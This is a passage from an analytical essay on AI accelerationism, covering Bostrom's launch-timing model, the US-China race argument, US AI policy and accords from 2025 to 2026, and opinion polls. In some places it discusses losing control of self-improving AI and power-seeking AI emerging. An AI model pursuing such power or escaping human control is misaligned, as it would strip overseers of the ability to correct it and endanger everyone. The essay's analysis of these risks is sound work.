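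He may be right, but nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness, and even a little doubt restores the original argument. Bostrom estimated that a future in space could support at least 10²³ lives. For someone who accepts that figure and sees a 10% chance that the machines would feel nothing, the expected loss is at least 10²² lives, more than a trillion times eight billion.

Even a conscious AI could fill the universe with suffering, or with things that nobody has a reason to value. Barnett thinks unaligned machines might have values at least as interesting as ours, and he points to factory farms as evidence that humans are not especially kind. That criticism is fair, but it gives no reason to expect better of an AI that had killed eight billion people.

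His better defence is that nobody can predict the distant future. Experts disagree about what a housing law will do in twenty years, so a claim that delaying AI will improve the next billion years deserves suspicion. A delay might only postpone the day when machines take over. Unpredictability is a strong objection to most plans for improving the far future. Extinction is a partial exception, because if humanity is gone next century, it will still be gone a million years later. But nobody can confidently predict whether a particular delay would prevent extinction or only postpone it.

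### Consent, and people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's comparison with surgery fails on consent, because a patient agrees to risk only their own life, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's. Haggstrom calls Bostrom's failure to mention consent "shockingly elitist". He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes that developers should need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

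Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that a patient makes the final decision about treatment but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that such an analysis is useful here too, whoever ought to decide. He also doubts that the real decision will come from a fully legitimate process. This is a good defence of calculating the risks, but it doesn't meet Haggstrom's demand, because a favourable average outcome doesn't give anybody permission to risk other people's lives.

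Accelerationists can reply that dying people have not consented to a pause. One participant in the discussion compares a government that blocks AI research to someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. The comparison would be fair if the surgeon's treatment endangered only the patient. Most people accept that a hospital may withhold an experimental treatment that could kill everyone in the building, even from a patient who wants it and will die without it.

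Bostrom also leaves out people who have not been born. Haggstrom calls Bostrom's explanation of this choice "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets him publish a case for haste and then say that it isn't his advice. Bostrom replies that he explored the impersonal view, which counts future people, in earlier papers, and that working out what each moral view implies is normal philosophy. He says he would not argue that the person-affecting view, which leaves them out, is correct, or that he would endorse it "all-things-considered". He treats it as one view in a "moral parliament", which gives some weight to each of several moral views. He originally planned an analysis from the impersonal view too, but now says it might never get done.

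His formula gives a rough estimate of what that analysis would show. If only humanity's survival counts, the harm from waiting is the risk that something else destroys humanity first, rather than the death rate. On Ord's figures, that risk is at most about 0.1% a year. If the starting risk from launching is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about 39 years, when it reaches 1%. That wait is four times as long as in Bostrom's version, with the same assumptions about the technology.

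People do not have to adopt the impersonal view completely for it to affect when they would launch. One reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk and the same rate of progress, a purely self-interested population would launch after eight months and expect to live 1,120 years. The population willing to give up 10% would wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008 years. The longer wait would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

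Many living people are probably that generous. Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, objects that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. A count of healthy years leaves out all of these wishes. Bostrom considers love between relatives, but only relatives who are already alive. He thinks it roughly cancels out, because people who want time for their grandchildren balance people who want a quick cure for their parents.

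The evidence on how much people care about humanity's survival is mixed. Another participant cites experiments by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which most people, when asked directly, did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. But the share who found it uniquely bad rose from about a quarter to about three-quarters when the researchers told people that the future would otherwise be very good. Haggstrom suspects that the average person would think it crazy to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life.

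### Who gains, and who dies

An average lifespan of 1,400 years need not mean that everyone lives that long. In the extreme case where only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the treatment, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. But if half of humanity received it, the simple threshold would still be 94%, because each recipient would gain so many years. The calculation can therefore favor taking a large risk even when the treatment is distributed very unjustly, which is a reason to distrust it as a guide to what is fair.

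The same problem appears in a footnote, where Bostrom says that the chance of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then as good as killing 97% of people for certain and giving the survivors 1,400 years of life. A reader argues that the second deal is plainly monstrous, and that the first is even worse for anyone who cares about the future, since it will probably leave no survivors. Bostrom answers that allowing technology to advance may differ morally from killing people, and that a certain massacre produces far more unequal outcomes than the gamble does. Both distinctions are reasonable, but his model includes neither.

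The model also has no outcome worse than death. Several readers worry more about an AI that obeys a small group of people and keeps everyone else in permanent servitude. Another reader replies that rulers with perfect machines would have no economic use for servants, though they might still enjoy dominating people. If permanent servitude is a real possibility, a launch that kills nobody could still be a disaster, and the acceptable risks are lower than those in Bostrom's tables.

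### Whether delay makes AI safer

The number that matters most in these calculations is also the least certain. For a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom's basic model gives these results:

| How much of the risk research removes each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

If research achieves almost nothing, waiting leads to more deaths with almost no gain in safety. A short wait is enough when research works very quickly, and the long waits fall between these two cases. Barnett believes that technologies become safe mainly through use, which puts him near the top of the table, where an immediate launch is also the best choice under Bostrom's model.

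That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because Bostrom's equations can also support a permanent ban. If waiting does not reduce the risk and people discount the future by 3% a year, launching immediately is worthwhile only when the risk is below 44%, or below 72% if life afterwards is twice as good. Above those limits, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Someone who thinks that the danger is very high and that research cannot reduce it, which is close to Yudkowsky's position, can reach this result.

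A little evidence suggests that a late delay can help. If the model that OpenAI released in November 2026 really is safer than the GPT-6.1 Astra it had held back, a few weeks of work on a finished model improved safety, as Bostrom's idea of a late burst of progress would suggest. But passing a company's tests does not show that a model is unlikely to cause extinction. Nobody can know whether the right wait is eight months or forty years until researchers can measure that risk well enough to see it fall.

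## 2025 and 2026: acceleration in government, elections and public opinion

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Three days later Trump signed a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

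Dominance is a relative goal, so a country can stay ahead either by developing AI faster or by holding its rivals back. Neither requires believing that the world needs superintelligence sooner. But in practice Trump was removing restraints on AI development, including those on the most capable systems. The result was close to full accelerationism, justified by national power rather than by thermodynamics or cheaper goods.

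The venture capitalist David Sacks, whom Trump appointed to the new post of Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, was responsible for much of the work. Sacks co-signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which was published that July under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan opens with a statement from Trump that unchallenged technological dominance is a "national security imperative".

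*America's AI Action Plan* is more literally accelerationist than the January order because it proposes building data centres, power supplies and chip factories, with faster permits for all of them. The first heading on its official list is "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". A later heading covers breakthroughs in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a recap from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this means a new programme at the Pentagon's research agency, a "hackathon" to look for weaknesses in AI systems, and guidelines to help federal agencies test models for themselves. The plan would therefore speed up some safety research too, but it sets no level of danger at which anyone would have to stop.

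### Blocking the states

With little federal law on AI, the states wrote their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The moratorium's supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

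In December Trump tried another route with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law alone, so he relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to name the most onerous laws, and the states that had passed them would lose access to part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

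Trump's main complaint was that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups. That is a reasonable argument for one national law, but it has no bearing on how strict that law should be. Trump wanted the law to be "minimally burdensome". He also objected that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

He asked Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, but told them to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI, and left room for other exemptions. A partial accelerationist would exempt almost the opposite set of laws, because the harms these laws address can be grave, but legislators can see them happen and tighten the rules afterwards. California's 2025 law on developers' safety plans had no such exemption,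 though it addresses the kind of harm that might leave nobody to tighten the rules. Congress had not passed such a federal law by July 2026, when AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the White House's framework as a proposal. The framework would override state laws and create no new regulator.

### Voluntary checks

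By 2026 AI was good enough at finding software flaws to worry people in government who were not concerned about extinction. On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that he treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. He told agencies to strengthen the government's own computers against AI-enabled attacks, which fits Vitalik Buterin's idea of defence. He set up only voluntary arrangements for frontier developers, including a 30-day window in which the government can review a new model.

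Sacks seems to have influenced this order even after leaving his post. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, calls him the "former AI czar" and says that Trump rejected a stronger draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. It is unclear how much changed, because Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) notes that the final text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Either the leaked draft was already the weaker one or the changes were small.

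The White House then decided to keep its method of vetting models secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. This secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good, but it is unlikely to stop developers from training their models to pass, because the companies in that group are the developers.

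On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only machines that outdo the best humans. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding"; *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) more usefully calls it voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them on the same day.

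| Step | What it promotes | Safeguards or exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 order | Removal of Biden's rules | None |
| July 2025 plan | Data centres, power, wider use of AI | Research on control and testing |
| December 2025 order | An end to burdensome state laws | Child safety, data-centre infrastructure, states' own use of AI |
| June 2026 order | Cooperation with developers | Cyber defence, voluntary review of new models |
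| September 2026 Accord | Continued fast development | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight |

The last two steps are a change of tone. In 2025 the administration treated oversight mainly as an obstacle, and by the autumn of 2026 it was asking companies for auditors. The policy now involves more inspection, but it is still fully accelerationist, because none of the five steps would delay a model that failed its checks unless the developer agreed.

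### The argument from the race

Racing China is the reason that comes up most often in these documents, and it persuades many people who do not care for Marc Andreessen's philosophy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set it out fairly before attacking it. It needs four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to take control of everyone else.
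- A country's safety depends on who that is.
- A rival is already racing, or will be.

If all four are true, slowing down looks more dangerous than racing, because the rival gets there anyway and then dictates terms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this reasoning with a simple game in which two countries each choose whether to race. They then change the scores to reflect their objections. The scores below are for one country.

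| The country's choice | Racers' scores: rival holds back | Racers' scores: rival races | Critics' scores: rival holds back | Critics' scores: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With the racers' scores, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country scores higher by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2, though both would have got 3 by holding back. The critics lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because hurrying makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate.

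Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but this is true only of strict dominance. By their scores, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A government that thought it couldn't influence its rival, and saw even a small chance that the rival would race, should therefore still race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore depends on one country's choice influencing the other's. They argue that when one country races, it convinces the other that it must race too, so the expectation of a race becomes self-fulfilling. If racing makes the rival certain to race, a country that races scores 1. A country that holds back scores 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 otherwise, so restraint is better as long as the rival has less than a two-thirds chance of racing anyway. Under the scores used by advocates of racing,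 the limit is one-third. These limits are rough illustrations, because the numbers were meant only to rank the outcomes. Restraint can therefore make sense even for someone who accepts those advocates' view of the stakes, provided that the rival is persuadable.

They also mention in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than defeat. If so, a mutual race could score below zero, the score for losing, and racing would be a mistake even against a rival who was sure to race. They take no position on that case.

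### Is China racing?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China and the United States are racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes, and China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the subject and concludes that almost all the talk of such a race has come from people linked to the United States. They add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some highly capable chips to China.

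Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, is less reassuring. He thinks fear of falling behind has weakened regulation in China too, though less than in America because the Communist Party keeps its strict rules on content. He quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and notes that in 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license generative AI services before release.

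These accounts are consistent if China wants to lead in AI but has no crash programme for superintelligence. A country that wants better factories and chatbots could accept limits on superintelligence without giving up much. But the evidence consists of public speeches and published rules, which would look much the same if China had a secret programme. This evidence is enough to justify testing whether China would negotiate, but too weak to justify assuming that it would comply.

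### Does the first to arrive keep the lead?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries should give up safety rules for speed, and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". This trade makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers down considerably, and getting there first improves security overall.

His best evidence is that the American lead has shrunk. On a popular site where users compare chatbots, the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and only 1.7% ahead in February 2025. Over 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Methods spread as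 researchers change jobs, many developers publish their models, and the cost of matching an older model falls quickly.

Some of that convergence is an artefact of the tests. When two models both get nearly every question right, the gap between their scores has to be small, even if one is much better at harder work. Both sides can also use a short lead to support their case. Abiri infers that it is not worth giving up safety for, but someone who favours racing can answer that a country only months ahead has no time to waste.

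Abiri's evidence that rules barely slow companies down is weaker. He argues that clear rules can help developers by reducing uncertainty, but he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental law. Cleaner cars took years to design, so a three-month delay for safety testing would matter much less to a carmaker than to an AI developer whose models go out of date in six months.

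### The racers' best answer

The record of 2024 may also be a poor guide to what happens once AI does most AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI could then speed up its own improvement, with better AI acting as a larger and faster research staff that builds still better AI. They report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

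Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time researchers double their total effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, because good ideas then run out faster than the new AI researchers can find them. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half.

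If the leader's research runs ten times as fast, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues accept that a country might turn a modest lead into a decisive one in this way, for example in cyberwarfare. This is the best reply to Abiri's figures, and it gives racers a reason to worry about a lead of a few months.

It is far from certain. The estimates of r rest on little data, and some evidence suggests that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent an explosion altogether. Theft can also erase a lead, because a rival that copied the leading model could start its own explosion from the same point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while only the top level would stop a determined attack by a major state.

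The answer also weakens the racers' case because a country gains a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI at the end. People are most likely to lose control during an explosion, because they check less of the work and have less time to fix what they find. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to find out how much AI research the companies have automated and to develop ways of constraining an explosion, and they do not recommend racing.

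### Which danger is greater?

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race carries three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and everyone might lose control of the resulting AI. Only the danger of losing the race is a reason to develop AI faster.

A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may start a war before that happens. Rendall and colleagues admit that neither the United States nor China is likely to bomb a nuclear power over its data centres while most politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. They also point out that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over anyway.

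Leopold Aschenbrenner used the risk of losing control of AI as an argument for racing. In 2024 he wrote that if the United States had a "healthy lead", it could "cash in" part of that lead, using the extra months for alignment when they mattered most. This is the most sensible form of racing, and it resembles Bostrom's idea of using up a lead on safety. But the plan requires a government to give up part of its lead just when it is worth most. It also requires China to wait quietly and Americans to trust whoever controls the AI. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could lead to dictatorship in the United States.

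Racers also make Amodei's point that researchers learn little about alignment from weak models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. They add that much safety research is testing, which is useful only if somebody can stop development when the results are bad, and a country determined to win has given up that option.

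Success at alignment would not be enough either. An obedient AI could still help a tyrant, frighten a rival into war, or bring about the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Fixing those problems requires laws and treaties, and better AI does little to help people agree on them faster.

Countries have alternatives to racing and giving up. One is deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage any project to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed this in 2025 and called it mutual assured AI malfunction. Deterrence might give countries a few more years. But if data centres become too secure to hack, governments will be able to threaten only missile strikes, and one might hit the wrong building.

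Countries give up much less by sharing safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear launches, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. The same reasoning applies to alignment, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. A treaty limiting AI would do more, but it would need inspectors and become harder to enforce as developers found methods that require fewer chips.

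Like Shane Legg's point about careful developers, the race argument is a sound objection to stopping unilaterally, but American policymakers have drawn a much broader conclusion from it. Requiring a developer to test models or publish safety plans delays it by weeks, so even a lead of a few months would survive. People who make the race argument also need to show that an agreed slowdown is impossible, and so far they have mostly assumed it.

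### Alliances between people who disagree

Dario Amodei and David Sacks both welcomed the White House Accord, for opposite reasons. Amodei told reporters it was "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and, according to Basu, treated the matter as closed. The page mentions future "laws or regulations" in terms vague enough to fit both views.

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that the White House had given the companies until the end of the month to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before anyone has said what the auditors should check. Auditors could still ease the race problem on a smaller scale, because if all six companies accept the same checks, none of them falls behind the others by being careful. But a company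 that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and the Accord has no penalty for ignoring a bad report.

Some of the companies' own staff want more than that. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Reports like this do not show how many employees hold each view, and insiders can be wrong. But these employees have used the models, and many own shares that would lose value if releases were delayed, so they have little reason to exaggerate the danger.

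Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company would not remove the risk. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their best systems internally first, so a model the public never sees could still do the research that leads to its successor.

Safety researchers and accelerationists formed an odder alliance against Anthropic. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the complaint is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, from both groups. The signatories include Max Tegmark, whose institute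 organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and Steven Pinker, who has dismissed fears of an AI takeover for years.

People who agree that a company's conduct contradicts its warnings may still disagree about which of the two should change. A safety researcher may think the warnings are true and Anthropic should act on them. An accelerationist may think they are false and serve to bring in rules that hurt smaller rivals, as in Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers.

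The statement is therefore decent evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one camp, but not that accelerationists have come to fear extinction or that safety researchers have stopped fearing it. It also does not refute Anthropic's defence, which is again the race argument. A better sign of a lasting alliance would be both groups supporting the same bill, most likely one requiring companies to disclose what they are doing. Safety researchers want that information to judge the danger, and accelerationists who think the danger is invented should expect the information to show that they are right.

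### The 2026 midterm elections

Accelerationists entered the campaign early. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour rapid AI development and a single, light national standard, and opposes those who want strict state laws. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates of either party who want AI safeguards.

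The industry did not get the result it wanted from its spending. After the vote, Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

Transformer also found that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local contests, so the results are weak evidence of how voters view acceleration. When one party wins nearly everywhere, groups that backed its candidates look successful whatever they campaigned for. The clearest lesson is that a very large fund could not make rapid AI development a winning cause. Politicians who had feared the fund's money may now be more willing to vote for AI rules.

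### What researchers and the public want

The largest survey of AI researchers found no majority for any one pace of AI progress. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally.

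| Preferred pace | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| The current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) About 35% wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster. The assumption at the end of the question meant that respondents did not have to worry that China or a careless company would pull ahead, yet they still split almost evenly. So researchers in 2023 disagreed about speed itself, as well as about who would win the race.

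Many of them also took the dangers seriously. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of those surveyed saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But the "current speed" in the question meant the speed in 2023, so a researcher who was content with it then might well want slower progress than that of late 2026.

The American public is much more cautious. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans preferred to keep the rules.

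Gallup's question paired slower development with data security, which few people oppose. A poll of 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 asked more directly about superhuman AI. Of those polled, 64% said that nobody should develop it, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, commissioned the poll and campaigns for such restrictions, so the wording deserves some suspicion. Even so, a gap of 59 points is hard to explain by wording alone.

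In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked the public and about 1,000 AI experts the same questions about AI. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with only 17% of the public. The two groups had similar views on regulation, with 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worrying more that the government would not go far enough, and 21% and 30% worrying more that it would go too far. Since most experts were optimistic about AI and most feared too little regulation, at least some must have held both views. That combination is closer to partial accelerationism than to the policy the federal government adopted the following year.
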